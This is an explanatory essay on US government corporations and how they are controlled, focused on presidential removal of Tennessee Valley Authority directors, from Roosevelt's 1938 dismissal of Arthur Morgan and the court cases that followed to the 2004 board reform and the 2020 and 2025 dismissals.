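# Government corporations as vehicles for state technology projects, from the Tennessee Valley Authority to the Postal Service

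## What a government corporation is and how it can be controlled

A government corporation is a separate legal entity that a legislature creates by statute to run a business-like activity for the state. One example is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which sells electricity in most of Tennessee and parts of six other states. The statute is the corporation's charter and sets its purpose, powers, board and finances. Congress writes each federal charter separately because the federal government, unlike the American states, has no general law under which people can form companies. Federal corporations therefore all differ somewhat.

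Congress has issued charters since 1791, though most came after 1900, according to Kosar's *Congressional or Federal Charters* (2005). Early examples include the first and second Banks of the United States, in which the government and private investors both held shares. The federal government first owned a whole company in 1903, when it bought the Panama Railroad Company from its French owners. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government Corporations* (updated 2011) traces most of the later growth in government corporations to the First World War, the Depression and the Second World War. After each emergency, the government abolished many of the new corporations or merged them into ordinary agencies.

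The number of government corporations today depends on the definition used. The Congressional Research Service counted 17, using a definition that requires a market-oriented product or service and revenue that roughly covers costs. Congress instead defined the term with a list in the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, which names 16 "wholly owned" corporations and 10 of "mixed ownership". The list still includes the Pennsylvania Avenue Development Corporation, which closed in 1996, and one entry is an official rather than a corporation, the Secretary of Housing and Urban Development when running a mortgage insurance fund. The law professor A. Michael Froomkin counted more than forty in *Reinventing the Government Corporation* (1995), including shareholder-owned companies. When GAO, the audit office of Congress, surveyed such bodies, it asked each one to report its own legal status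 and cite the supporting law.

### What changes when a department becomes a corporation

A government corporation is a legal person separate from the government that owns it. It can hold property, make contracts, borrow, and sue and be sued in its own name. A contractor in a dispute with a department normally has to go through a slow claims process and, after winning, may have to wait for Congress to vote the money, while a corporation can settle promptly from its own funds. Separate legal status also limits what the government owes. Froomkin writes that the United States is not liable for the debts of even a corporation it owns outright, unless some law provides otherwise.

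A government corporation is still bound by the Constitution. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the passenger railway, was part of the government for purposes of individual rights, although Congress had declared in its charter that it was not a government agency. Justice Scalia pointed out that a state could otherwise bring back racial segregation on trains by running them through a corporation.

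Managers notice the difference between a department and a corporation most in funding and staffing. A department is funded by appropriations, money that the legislature usually votes each year, and must generally return what it has not spent. Many corporations are self-financing, meaning they pay for their operations from sales, fees or borrowing. They can carry money over from year to year and commit to projects that last several years. Congress has also exempted many of them from civil-service rules on pay and tenure, and some from the Freedom of Information Act. None of these freedoms is automatic, because a corporation remains subject to the general laws on federal agencies except where Congress has exempted it.

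A board takes the place of a minister or department head. Marshall Dimock, an academic writing in 1949, thought a board was essential and that a separate body with its own directors was inherently more likely to succeed than a department. Harold Seidman, a scholar of public administration, replied that private companies need boards because they have several owners to represent, whereas a government corporation has only one. In 1981 the National Academy of Public Administration agreed with Seidman and recommended a single administrator with an advisory board in most cases. Congress has still mostly preferred governing boards, and in 2011 all but two of the 17 corporations on the Congressional Research Service list had one. Supporters and critics of the corporate form both tend to have in mind that a part-time board of outsiders stands between the chief executive and the politicians.

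### Why legislatures choose the form

Franklin Roosevelt's *Call for Legislation to Create the Tennessee Valley Authority* (1933) asked Congress for a corporation "clothed with the power of Government" that would also have "the flexibility and initiative of a private enterprise". Roosevelt wanted it to plan for a whole river basin and to work on flood control, soil erosion, reforestation and the spread of industry as well as electric power.

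Harry Truman set out a narrower test in his budget message of January 1947 (Truman Library, 1947). He wrote that the corporate form suits mainly commercial programmes, meaning those that produce revenue, could at least potentially cover their own costs, and involve many business-type dealings with the public. Such programmes need more flexibility than an ordinary appropriation allows. By this test the TVA's power business qualifies easily, but its flood control and reforestation do not, because they are not sold to individual customers. Truman expected further study to show that some corporations ought to become agencies, and that some agencies would work better with corporate powers.

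Congress has not kept to the test. The Legal Services Corporation and the Corporation for Public Broadcasting perform no commercial function and depend on annual appropriations. According to the Congressional Research Service, a main reason for calling them corporations was to shield them from central management agencies and general management laws.

Froomkin finds four motives behind the corporations that Congress has created since 1945: efficiency, political insulation, subsidy and subterfuge. Supporters usually cite efficiency, which is the hardest of the four to establish. Few government corporations face real competitors. Investors who expect a federal rescue have little reason to monitor a company's finances, and a hostile takeover is impossible when the government holds a majority. But Froomkin finds at most weak evidence that government corporations are less efficient than private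 ones. A high return on capital is poor evidence of efficiency, because it may come from cheap credit or a monopoly instead of good management.

Self-financing helps insulate a government corporation from Congress. A department needs a new appropriation each year, so its opponents can cut off its funding by withholding their votes. A self-financing corporation continues until Congress passes a law to stop it. That takes both houses and usually the President's signature, so a blocking minority in one house is enough to protect it. Froomkin is wary of this insulation because taking an activity "out of politics" also moves it away from the voters.

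Subsidy and subterfuge both depend on borrowing that stays out of the official budget. A corporation can raise money and pass the benefit to farmers, students or home buyers without increasing the official deficit. But this borrowing costs the public more. The Financing Corporation, which borrowed $15 billion to support the insurance fund for savings and loan associations, paid interest rates 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points higher than the Treasury would have. Froomkin estimates that this added as much as $165 million a year.

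### From department to private company

The forms range from a plain department to something close to an ordinary company. The Post Office of 1947 was a department, with the President giving it orders and Congress setting its prices. In his budget message that year, Truman told Congress that he was instructing the Postmaster General to economise, and he asked Congress to raise postage rates because closing a deficit of about $350 million required legislation.

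In a wholly owned corporation, the state holds all the equity. US law lists the TVA as wholly owned, though it has no stock. A mixed-ownership corporation is one that US law lists as owned partly by the government and partly by others, such as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits. The Treasury had put in $150 million of its capital and the Federal Reserve System $139 million, according to the Truman Library's text. By 1995, the government no longer held shares in most of the corporations still listed as mixed-ownership.

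Congress has also chartered private companies for public purposes. The government held no stock in the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, but the President appointed some of its directors. A government-sponsored enterprise is a shareholder-owned company with a federal charter and special privileges, especially in borrowing. The best known is Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from lenders. Investors have long assumed that the government would repay Fannie Mae's debts, although no law requires it to. This belief is known as an implicit guarantee. *The Quasi Government* (Moe and Kosar, 2005) places Fannie Mae among hybrids that have legal traits of both the public and private sectors, along with In-Q-Tel, a venture investor for the intelligence agencies.

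The Postal Service fits none of these headings. Title 39 of the U.S. Code makes it an "independent establishment" of the executive branch, outside any department. Kosar notes that federal law never clearly defines the phrase. The general definition excludes the Postal Service by name, and the other bodies with the same status include several scholarship foundations. The Congressional Research Service counts the Postal Service as a government corporation because in practice it operates like one, selling a service under the direction of an 11-member board, although it appears on neither of the lists in Title 31. The President appoints nine of the board's members, called governors, with the Senate's consent, and no more than five of the nine may belong to one party.

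### Five channels of control

A government can steer a government corporation by appointing and dismissing its directors, controlling its money, issuing formal directions, requiring audits and reports, or subjecting it to an outside regulator. It can use nearly all of these methods at once on a department, but a corporation's charter usually limits some and rules out others.

The government can control a corporation through appointments only if it appoints a majority of the directors. The President chose five of the second Bank of the United States' 25 directors and could dismiss only those five, so private investors controlled an institution with great influence over the money supply. Directors in such a minority may not even learn what the corporation is doing. Froomkin reports evidence that private directors in more than one corporation have shut the President's appointees out of important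 decisions. The appointees' role is also unclear. In a case about the Union Pacific railroad around 1900, the Supreme Court held that government directors had the same powers as the others "and no more".

Funding is a legislature's strongest means of controlling a department, so it has less control over a corporation that finances itself. Under the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, wholly owned corporations submit a yearly "business-type budget" to the President, who sends it to Congress. Congress may cut or restrict the budget but seldom does, since members have little reason to study complicated projections that barely affect the federal budget. The government can still control corporations by lending to them. Truman wanted wholly owned corporations to borrow only from the Treasury, at a rate that covered the Treasury's own costs.

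A government can formally direct a corporation without replacing its directors. In British law, the standard form is the general direction, a formal instruction on policy from a minister to a public corporation. American practice is less clear, and the National Academy of Public Administration complained that a governing board blurs the line of authority from the President or a department secretary to the chief executive, leaving it uncertain who may instruct whom. Congress can always change the charter, but private shareholders may then claim compensation on the grounds that the change has reduced the value of their property. To guard against such claims, Congress has written into many charters a right to amend or repeal them at will.

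Audits usually show the government what a corporation has done only after the fact. Froomkin observes that federal audits of corporations concentrate on the balance sheet and show little about whether a corporation is serving its public purpose. In 2011, no single executive branch agency or committee in either house of Congress was responsible for overseeing government corporations as a group. Scrutiny tended to follow signs of financial trouble or wrongdoing.

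A federally chartered corporation may have no outside regulator. Its charter generally prevents states from regulating it, and Congress has not always assigned a federal regulator instead. In 1995 no federal agency claimed the power to regulate Sallie Mae, a shareholder-owned company that Congress had created to buy student loans. Sallie Mae could borrow cheaply because of its federal connection. The Clinton administration decided to lend to students directly because of evidence that they had gained nothing from this cheap borrowing.

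### Dismissal at will and for cause

Once a director is in office, the power to dismiss matters more than the power to appoint. A director who serves at will can be dismissed for any reason or none, including a disagreement about policy. A director with for-cause protection can be dismissed only on grounds named in law, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and so can refuse the President's wishes and stay until the term ends.

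The Constitution has no clause on the President's power to remove officials, and for most of a century two Supreme Court cases defined the scope of that power. In the first, *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court struck down a law that barred the President from dismissing a postmaster without the Senate's consent, reasoning that the executive power includes the power to remove executive officers.

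In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court reached the opposite result for the Federal Trade Commission, a regulator led by several commissioners. It upheld their for-cause protection, reasoning that the commission's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" rather than executive. Dozens of boards came to have similar protection, but the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026).

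Neither of the older cases concerned a corporation. Most charters that let the President appoint directors have no rule on dismissal, and Froomkin argued in 1995 that courts should read into these charters at least a power to dismiss for good cause. The President cannot remove a director he did not appoint, such as one elected by private shareholders, unless a statute specifically allows it.

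## Roosevelt's removal of Arthur Morgan from the Tennessee Valley Authority

Franklin Roosevelt dismissed Arthur Morgan, the chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, in March 1938. Morgan had publicly accused the other two directors of dishonesty and would not give the President any evidence. The Authority's charter contains two rules on dismissing directors, but neither covered this case. Morgan sued for his salary, and the courts had to decide whether a President could dismiss a director for reasons that the charter did not mention.

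### The board and removal clauses of 1933

The *Tennessee Valley Authority Act of 1933* gave the corporation a full-time board of three directors. The President appointed them with the Senate's consent and named one chairman. The first three had terms of three, six and nine years, and later directors had nine-year terms. Two directors made a quorum. Directors could not hold another job or have a financial interest in a power or fertiliser company, and they had to "profess a belief in the feasibility and wisdom of this Act".

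The Act gave the chairman no special authority. The board as a whole exercised all the corporation's powers, including the power to hire and dismiss staff outside the civil-service laws.

Section 4(f) allows Congress to remove a director "at any time by a concurrent resolution" of the Senate and the House. A concurrent resolution does not go to the President for signature, so Congress could remove a director the President wanted to keep, and it did not need to give a reason. The power appears, oddly, at the end of a sentence about choosing a treasurer and the bonds the treasurer must post.

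Section 6 of the Tennessee Valley Authority Act bans political tests in hiring and promotion, and requires the President to remove any director he finds has broken the ban. The Act mentions no other ground for dismissal by the President.

### Three directors with equal power

Arthur Morgan was a civil engineer famous for flood-control work in Ohio and the president of Antioch College. Harcourt Morgan, not related to him, was an agricultural scientist and president of the University of Tennessee. David Lilienthal was a 34-year-old lawyer from Wisconsin's utility regulator.

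According to *Crisis Behind The TVA*, a history in Invention & Technology magazine, Roosevelt and Arthur Morgan, the chairman, both expected Morgan to run the corporation and the other two directors to serve under him as specialists. Roosevelt did not explain this to the other two, and the Act made all three equal. Congress had also left open how much weight to give regional planning, farming, flood control and electricity (Financial History, 2022). In the summer of 1933, the directors divided the work by expertise over Arthur Morgan's objections, giving Harcourt Morgan full autonomy over agriculture and Lilienthal full autonomy over electric power.

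Arthur Morgan wanted the TVA to show what planning could achieve for a whole region, including its schools, housing and small industries. His colleagues saw some of his ideas as meddling. They rejected his proposal that all employees sign a moral code, according to the University Press of Mississippi's description of *FDR's Utopian*, a biography of Morgan. Lilienthal distrusted social planning from above and wanted local communities to control their own affairs.

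Arthur Morgan and Lilienthal disagreed most sharply over the private power companies. Morgan thought that open conflict would lead to duplicate power lines and lasting bitterness, and that reasonable negotiation could avoid both. Lilienthal expected the companies to fight any public supplier that sold electricity cheaply. By 1933 the companies had brought electricity to only 3 percent of the valley's farms, according to the Tennessee Encyclopedia's *Tennessee Valley Authority*. Lilienthal wanted to sell power through town utilities and rural cooperatives, to which the Act gave preference.

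Roosevelt let the chairman try his approach first. In January 1934 the TVA signed a contract to share the market with Commonwealth and Southern, a holding company that controlled nearly all the private utilities in the valley and whose president was Wendell Willkie. Lilienthal had negotiated the contract reluctantly. The TVA bought some local companies and agreed to stay out of the rest of Commonwealth and Southern's territory until at least three months after finishing the Norris Dam.

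About six months later, stockholders sued to stop the Alabama Power Company from carrying out the contract, arguing that the TVA had no constitutional right to sell electricity. The Supreme Court upheld the contract by eight votes to one in February 1936, but did not decide whether the government could run local distribution systems. By then Lilienthal and Harcourt Morgan were voting against the chairman on almost everything.

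Lilienthal's three-year term ended that spring, which gave Roosevelt a chance to change the majority without dismissing anyone. Arthur Morgan asked Roosevelt not to reappoint Lilienthal and threatened to resign if he did. Morgan also proposed that the chairman should nominate a general manager and that the board should decide policy only by unanimous vote, which would have given him a veto. Roosevelt was facing an election and hoped to create similar authorities on other rivers, so he needed to avoid a public resignation. He reappointed Lilienthal and persuaded Arthur Morgan, whose term ran until 1942, to stay.

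### The lawsuit and the marble claims

Morgan took his complaints to the press in 1937. In the *New Republic* in January, he described an unnamed colleague, clearly Lilienthal, as "ruled by a Napoleonic complex". His article in the *Atlantic Monthly* that September cast doubt on the honesty of both his colleagues. Roosevelt wrote that Morgan must withdraw the suggestion or support it with facts. Morgan replied that he had not meant to question their integrity.

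Eighteen utility companies were challenging the constitutionality of the TVA Act in court. In December 1937, during the trial, Morgan spread charges inside the TVA that its lawyers had acted unethically. John O'Brian, an outside lawyer working for the TVA on the case, reviewed the file on the engineers' testimony and spoke to several witnesses. He wrote to Morgan that the charges had "no real foundation in fact" and were demoralising the legal team. O'Brian was not neutral, since he had helped prepare the case, but Morgan gave him no specific facts to answer. In January 1939 the Supreme Court dismissed the companies' suit, ruling that they had no right to protection from competition, according to Financial History, and Willkie then sold the TVA a subsidiary for $78.4 million.

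The charge that led directly to Morgan's dismissal concerned a marble claim by George Berry, a union leader who became a senator for Tennessee in 1937. Berry and his partners had acquired 252 mineral leases, at $1 each, on land that the Norris Dam later flooded. Their agent kept signing leases after Roosevelt first outlined his plan for dams in the valley. Time magazine reported that Berry first claimed damages of $1,633,000 and later testified that the marble might be worth $3 billion.

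All three directors were suspicious of the claims but disagreed over how to fight them. Lilienthal and Harcourt Morgan followed the advice of the TVA's lawyers and voted for a conciliation agreement, under which an independent expert would value the marble without binding either side. Arthur Morgan feared that the agreement would weaken the TVA's right to contest the claims. The TVA later abandoned the agreement and, at his insistence, took the matter to a three-member federal commission. By early March 1938 the commission had found the claims worthless because nobody could quarry the marble at a profit, the news agency Western Newspaper Union reported.

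Arthur Morgan was therefore right about the marble. But on 3 March he told newspapers that the case showed a lack of "honesty, openness, decency, and fairness" in his colleagues' conduct. They had supported a non-binding valuation, but that did not show that they wanted Berry to be paid. In January they had complained privately to Roosevelt that Morgan was obstructing the board's work, though they had not accused him of dishonesty.

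### The hearings of March 1938

On 8 March, Roosevelt told reporters that he had called all three directors to the White House. A reporter asked whether the TVA Act allowed him to make a director resign. He replied that he had "not the faintest idea" and was interested only in the facts (*Excerpts from the Press Conference*, 1938).

Morgan had some reason to doubt that he would get an impartial hearing, because Roosevelt had already discussed it with Lilienthal, one of the parties. According to Invention & Technology, which draws on Lilienthal's journal, Roosevelt called Morgan "a befuddled old man" in a conversation on 3 March. Four days later, Roosevelt described his plan to question the directors and act as judge, which Lilienthal thought "a grand idea".

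The first hearing, on Friday 11 March, lasted about six hours, and the White House gave the press a stenographer's verbatim transcript. Roosevelt limited the hearing to the personal charges and excluded the arguments over policy. Morgan read a statement saying that such a meeting could not establish the facts and that proving his charges was "not the work of a morning". Roosevelt asked whether he would produce evidence if he had a week or two, but Morgan did not answer.

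The other directors explained their decisions on the Berry claims and on two power contracts that Morgan had criticised. They then complained that Morgan had talked privately with utility executives and a large potential customer while the TVA was in delicate negotiations with private interests. They also said he had failed to send Roosevelt a telegram as the board had directed and had interfered with the lawyers in the constitutional case.

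Roosevelt adjourned for a week so that Morgan could prepare a reply. On 18 March, Morgan again refused to take part, except to read some facts about the Berry claims. The Attorney General's *Power of the President to remove members of Tennessee Valley Authority* (1938), dated the same day, concluded that the TVA was an executive agency and that the President could therefore remove its directors.

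At the last hearing, on 21 March, Roosevelt read out his findings. He asked Morgan to withdraw the charges and promise to cooperate, or else resign, and gave him until the next afternoon to offer any reason against further action. Morgan did neither, and his dismissal took effect on 23 March.

Roosevelt's *Transmittal to Congress of the Record of the Removal of the Chairman* (1938) includes the dismissal letter, which gave three grounds:

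- Morgan had made "grave and libelous charges" against his colleagues without reasonable excuse.
- He had obstructed the TVA's work.
- He had refused to give the President the facts behind his charges or to answer questions about the obstruction.

The evidence for obstruction was weaker than the evidence for the other two grounds. Morgan's refusal to answer, for example, was on the public record. Roosevelt admitted that it is hard to tell dissent from obstruction on a board with several heads, and that a minority needs room to disagree. He said he had given Morgan the benefit of the doubt on each incident but could not ignore the number of them. He accepted the charge as true partly because Morgan had refused to deny it.

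Morgan insisted throughout that he would answer only to a committee of Congress. The charter gave this position some support, since only Congress had an express power to dismiss a director for any reason at all. Roosevelt objected that if officials could accuse one another and then refuse to explain themselves to the President, nobody could manage the executive branch. Morgan also weakened his position by publishing his charges in the newspapers before taking them to Congress.

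The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, put more of the blame on Roosevelt. It argued that week that he had chosen three men with opposite ideas to please different interests, then waited while they fought. The charter made this worse by giving each man an equal vote and a long term. Talbert's biography of Morgan, *FDR's Utopian*, says his fatal flaw was his deliberate neglect of politics, but also that his closeness to Roosevelt made his version of the TVA a showpiece of the New Deal. Invention & Technology is also kinder to his ideas than to his conduct, and says that several of his unpopular proposals pushed the board towards the same goals by more acceptable means. It quotes a TVA lawyer whom Morgan had obstructed, who thought Roosevelt had been right both to appoint him and to remove him.

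### The congressional inquiry

Morgan got his hearing before Congress, which set up a joint committee to investigate the TVA. The committee heard evidence on the Berry claims, among many other matters. Manly, a reporter for the *Chicago Tribune*, reported that James Fly, a TVA lawyer, denied there had been any private understanding to settle the claims out of court.

The committee also had the TVA's accounts examined. Twelve experts from the office of the Comptroller General, who audits federal spending for Congress, were already reviewing them. Senator James Davis, a Republican, argued that the public would not trust one government agency to check another. Time reported that Davis persuaded the chairman to add a private accountant from Pittsburgh and offered to find friends who would help pay.

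In 1939 a committee majority of five Democrats and one Republican found that the TVA had carried out its main purposes honestly and efficiently. Time quoted the majority as describing Morgan's charges as "without foundation, not supported by evidence". The Online Books Page, a library catalogue, lists minority views by committee members Davis, Jenkins and Wolverton. The majority's finding still carries some weight against Morgan, because he had chosen this forum and one Republican had joined the Democrats in rejecting his charges.

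### Morgan v. TVA in the district court

The committee's findings did not settle whether Roosevelt had been entitled to dismiss Morgan. Senator Bridges of New Hampshire had called the affair "an American Dreyfus case", after the French officer wrongly convicted of treason. Morgan sued in Tennessee for a declaration that his removal was unlawful and for back salary, which Time reported as $2,961.66.

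The TVA's lawyers conceded that Roosevelt had not relied on any ground for dismissal in the Act. The remaining questions were whether the Act limited the President to dismissals for political hiring and, if so, whether that limit was constitutional. The lawyers said they would challenge the limit as unconstitutional only if the court read the Act in Morgan's favour.

In *Morgan v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (1939), Judge Taylor of the federal district court in Knoxville did not decide whether Congress could constitutionally limit the president's power to remove TVA directors. He was willing to assume that it could under *Humphrey's Executor*, the Supreme Court's 1935 decision protecting members of the Federal Trade Commission from removal at will, but he held that Congress had not done so.

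Morgan relied on an old rule of interpretation, that a law which lists some things excludes those it leaves out. The Supreme Court had applied this rule to the trade commission's statute, which said the President "may" remove a commissioner on listed grounds. Taylor found that section 6 of the TVA Act works differently because it lists a case in which the President must dismiss a director. The rule therefore implies only that he does not have to dismiss directors in other cases, not that he is forbidden to.

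### The appeal

Morgan appealed to the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee. His lawyers argued that the charter allowed only two methods of removal, by Congress under section 4(f) and by the President under section 6. If Congress had wanted the President to take part in discretionary removals, they said, it would have required a joint resolution, which normally needs his signature. They also argued that the board members' nine-year terms, which are longer than a presidential term, were meant to stop a President from replacing the whole board. Finally, they said that Congress had created a corporation with the initiative of a private company, which suggested that it did not want the TVA under executive control.

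In *Morgan v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (1940), Judge Simons, writing for a three-judge court, rejected Morgan's claim that section 4(f) provided the only method of removal. The section does not state this, and Simons answered that courts should not infer a limit on the President's removal power. The Supreme Court had held in 1903 that taking that power away "requires plain language". Congress passed the TVA Act in 1933, after *Myers* had upheld a broad removal power and two years before *Humphrey's Executor* narrowed it, so its members had good reason to think the President could dismiss directors unless they clearly provided otherwise.

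Congress had shown in the Budget and Accounting Act of 1921 that it could explicitly restrict removal to listed grounds. That act listed the grounds for removing the Comptroller General, followed by "and for no other cause and in no other manner except by impeachment". The TVA Act contains nothing similar. Simons added that the Senate had confirmed James Pope as Morgan's successor while the suit was pending, after debating whether there was a vacancy to fill.

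Simons then looked at the Act as a whole. Some provisions, such as the annual reports, kept the TVA close to Congress, but many others gave the President a supervisory role. He had to approve land sales and the division of dam costs among navigation, flood control, power and other purposes. Section 17 also authorised him to investigate whether officials had given private parties an unfair advantage in matters concerning government dams in the valley. Simons treated the March hearings as an investigation under section 17, although Roosevelt's opinion had relied on his constitutional duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed.

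Simons also doubted whether the Constitution let Congress keep for itself the only discretionary power to remove executive officials. He did not have to decide this, because he read section 4(f) as adding a method of removal while leaving the President's power intact.

Morgan's last argument was that the TVA had "quasi-legislative" powers, like the Federal Trade Commission, and that *Humphrey's Executor* therefore protected him whatever the charter meant. Simons replied that the TVA builds dams, generates electricity and manages government property, and that executive departments had done much of this work before 1933. Its board adopts bylaws and makes decisions, as any company's board does, but does not judge disputes between citizens. He concluded that the TVA was "predominantly an administrative arm of the executive department".

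### Poor drafting or the kind of work?

The district court ruled against Morgan solely because of how the TVA Act was drafted. Judge Taylor assumed in Morgan's favour that Congress could protect the TVA's directors from removal by the president, but he found no such protection in the Act. The same two clauses would not have protected the directors of a regulatory agency either.

Better drafting might not have saved Morgan. If Congress had copied the Comptroller General's wording into the TVA Act, the appeals court could not have relied on the lack of plain language and would have had to decide whether the limit on removal was constitutional. Its view that the directors were executive officers would then have counted heavily against Morgan. *Constitutional Law* (1941), a comment in the *Washington University Law Quarterly*, also concluded from the cases that the President could remove a mainly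 executive officer whatever conditions Congress attached. It noted, though, that *Myers* was not an exact precedent, because the TVA Act listed particular methods and grounds of removal and the law on postmasters had not.

Some of the appeals court's textual reasoning is open to question. The demand for plain language came from the 1903 case, and Taylor acknowledged that *Humphrey's Executor* had since accepted a limit by implication. The trade commission's statute had no clause ruling out other causes, yet it protected the commissioners. Simons's point about timing partly answers this, since Congress could not have relied in 1933 on a decision from 1935. Pope's confirmation is much weaker evidence, because it shows what one house thought six years after both had passed the Act.

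Taylor's reading of the two clauses is more convincing. Section 6 forces a President to act against a director who gives jobs to political allies, even if he might prefer to overlook it. Section 4(f) lets Congress remove a director when the President refuses to. Both clauses are useful even if the President can dismiss directors at will. The nine-year term is harder to explain on this reading, because it would do little more than set a date by which a director must be reappointed or leave.

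The appeals court gave almost no weight to the TVA's corporate form. Morgan had argued that Congress chose a corporation to keep the TVA out of the President's control, but Simons looked at what the TVA did and who had done it before. Under that approach, a legislature cannot protect directors from removal simply by putting government work into a corporation.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Morgan's case in 1941. The clause allowing Congress to remove directors is still in the U.S. Code, attached to the sentence about the treasurer. Presidents have continued to treat directors as removable at will, and dismissed some in 2020 and 2025.

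The decision also affected the TVA's freedom to go to court. In 1987 the TVA sued the Department of Energy over payment for electricity. An executive order required agencies whose heads serve at the President's pleasure to take their legal disputes to the Attorney General before suing each other. *Resolution of Legal Dispute* (1987), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, relied on *Morgan* to conclude that the order covered the TVA. A district court disagreed because the TVA has its own authority to conduct lawsuits. The court did not decide whether the TVA's directors serve at the President's pleasure. The Claims Court then took over the case, suspended it and sent both sides to the Attorney General.

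## The Tennessee Valley Authority's board from three full-time directors to nine part-time ones

Arthur Morgan's dismissal in 1938 ended a quarrel among the TVA's directors but did not change the board's structure. Three full-time directors with equal votes continued to govern the TVA until 2006, when nine part-time directors took over under a law Congress passed in 2004. Presidents could dismiss directors under both arrangements. Donald Trump dismissed two in 2020 and three in 2025, with very different results.

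### Three directors who were also managers

The 1933 charter made the same three directors responsible for setting the TVA's policy and carrying it out. They set electricity rates, approved power stations, borrowed money and chose the senior staff. They later hired a general manager to handle daily business, but he worked for them and they could take back any decision. The TVA had no outside directors to question the managers.

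Critics in the 1980s and 1990s thought a three-member, full-time board was a poor way to run one of the country's largest power companies. Presidents chose the directors partly for political reasons, yet the directors managed a business that needed experienced executives. Two votes made a majority, so one new appointment could reverse a policy, and one vacancy could leave the other two directors deadlocked.

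Marvin Runyon, who had run Nissan's factory in Tennessee, became chairman in January 1988. He removed layers of management and cut thousands of jobs, which earned him the nickname "Carvin' Marvin". He claimed to have reduced overhead by more than 30 percent, and he began a freeze on electricity rates that lasted about ten years. Like Arthur Morgan, he legally had only one of the board's three votes, so he needed the support of at least one colleague to make these changes.

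The rate freeze pleased customers but left the TVA little money to repay its debts. In 1995, when the TVA owed about $26 billion, GAO auditors questioned whether it was viable in the long term. Runyon had left three years earlier to run the Postal Service. A separate board might have asked whether customers would gain more from lower debts than from frozen rates, but the TVA's directors both chose the policy and carried it out.

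### The law of 2004

Congress separated oversight of the TVA from its management. The board now sets goals, long-range plans, the budget and electricity rates, and it appoints a chief executive to run the TVA. The chief executive cannot be a director and serves at the board's pleasure. The directors also choose their chairman, a choice the president previously made.

The president appoints the nine directors with the Senate's consent, and at least seven must live in the area the TVA serves. They need management experience in a large organisation. They must affirm support for the TVA's objectives, which now include leadership in technology, cheap power and care for the environment, but they no longer have to profess a belief in the wisdom of the TVA Act. They receive about $45,000 a year and must meet at least four times a year. The law limits how many of the Postal Service's governors may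 belong to one party, but it sets no such limit for the TVA's directors.

Directors serve staggered five-year terms. About two seats come up each year, so a president can normally appoint a majority within three years by waiting for terms to expire. A director whose term has ended may stay until a successor takes office, but no later than the end of that year's session of Congress. Five directors make a quorum, regardless of how many seats are vacant.

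Congress added no for-cause protection and left the ruling in *Morgan v. TVA* in place. The president can therefore dismiss every director but not the chief executive, whom only the board can remove.

Outside scrutiny grew somewhat under the 2004 law, which required an audit committee and made the TVA file public reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of companies that sell shares and bonds to investors. Some members of Congress wanted more, and the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Tennessee Valley Authority Transparency Act of 2025* proposed opening board meetings further to the public.

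### The dismissals of August 2020

On 3 August 2020, Trump announced he was removing the chairman, James "Skip" Thompson, and another director, Richard Howorth. He made the announcement while meeting U.S. Tech Workers, a group that campaigns for limits on H-1B visas, which allow employers to bring in skilled foreign workers temporarily. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Tennessee Valley Authority board members over outsourcing controversy*, the group had criticised the TVA for laying off at least 64 American workers while making more use of these visas. Trump said he would remove more directors unless the TVA moved quickly to rehire its staff.

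Trump also objected to the pay of Jeff Lyash, the chief executive, which CBS News' *Trump moves to overhaul Tennessee Valley Authority leadership* put at $8 million a year. He wanted the board to hire a replacement for no more than $500,000. According to an Associated Press report carried by CKOM, a Canadian radio station, Trump himself had no authority to remove Lyash.

The threat over jobs worked almost at once. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump fires the Tennessee Valley Authority chair* (2020) reports that Lyash called the same day and promised to address the concerns about labour. Within days, the TVA dropped the outsourcing. The remaining directors knew exactly what Trump wanted, could easily provide it by keeping existing staff, and had reason to think they would lose their seats if they refused.

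The dismissals had no such effect on pay. Lyash stayed for more than four years, and his total compensation passed $10.5 million in the 2024 budget year (Mattise, 2025, *America's largest public utility just appointed a new CEO*). The TVA defended this by saying that it put him in the bottom quarter of the power industry and that electricity customers, not taxpayers, paid for it.

### The dismissals of 2025

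Trump began his second term with six directors in office and three seats empty. The Nashville Scene reported that the Senate had abandoned several of Joe Biden's nominees in late 2024. Trump could therefore have appointed three directors without dismissing anyone.

In March 2025 Tennessee's two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn and Bill Hagerty, published a column accusing the board of delaying a plan for a small nuclear reactor with studies and hurdles. Lyash, the chief executive, had announced his retirement, and the senators wanted an interim successor whom the president trusted. They warned that promoting an insider would waste the chance to recruit a better leader. Stephen Smith, who ran the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, called the column "reckless interference" and said the senators did not understand the risk of rushing a technology that was not ready.

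Trump dismissed Michelle Moore, a supporter of solar power, on 27 March. That left five directors, the minimum for a quorum, and on 31 March they promoted Don Moul, the chief operating officer, to chief executive. A day later Trump dismissed the chairman, Joe Ritch. The board had been weeks away from voting on its long-term energy plan, according to Camacho's *Trump fires TVA chair, leaves utility without a quorum* (2025). In June Trump dismissed a third director, Beth Geer, chief of staff to the former vice president Al Gore. Biden had appointed all three.

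Reports disagree about when Geer was dismissed, but the best-supported date is Tuesday 10 June. The Nashville radio station WPLN gave the day as Tuesday, and Hill Heat's *Nominations of Mitch Graves, Jeff Hagood, Randall Jones, and Arthur Graham* (2025) gave the date as 10 June. 3B Media News' *TRUMP FIRES A THIRD TVA BOARD MEMBER* (2025) cited an SEC filing of 10 June but reported that Geer's appointment had ended on Monday, 9 June. Utility Dive, a trade publication, placed all three dismissals in July, which cannot be right because the press had reported each of them before then.

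The administration gave no public reason for any of the three dismissals. The senators' column comes closest to a stated case for them, and E&E News' *Trump kneecaps TVA board ahead of major policy decisions* connected the column to the dismissals, which it described as "perfectly legal". If Trump wanted to keep Moul out, removing Ritch worked against that aim, because the board had already appointed Moul and could not replace him without a quorum. Moul took over on 9 April as planned.

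### Nine months without a quorum

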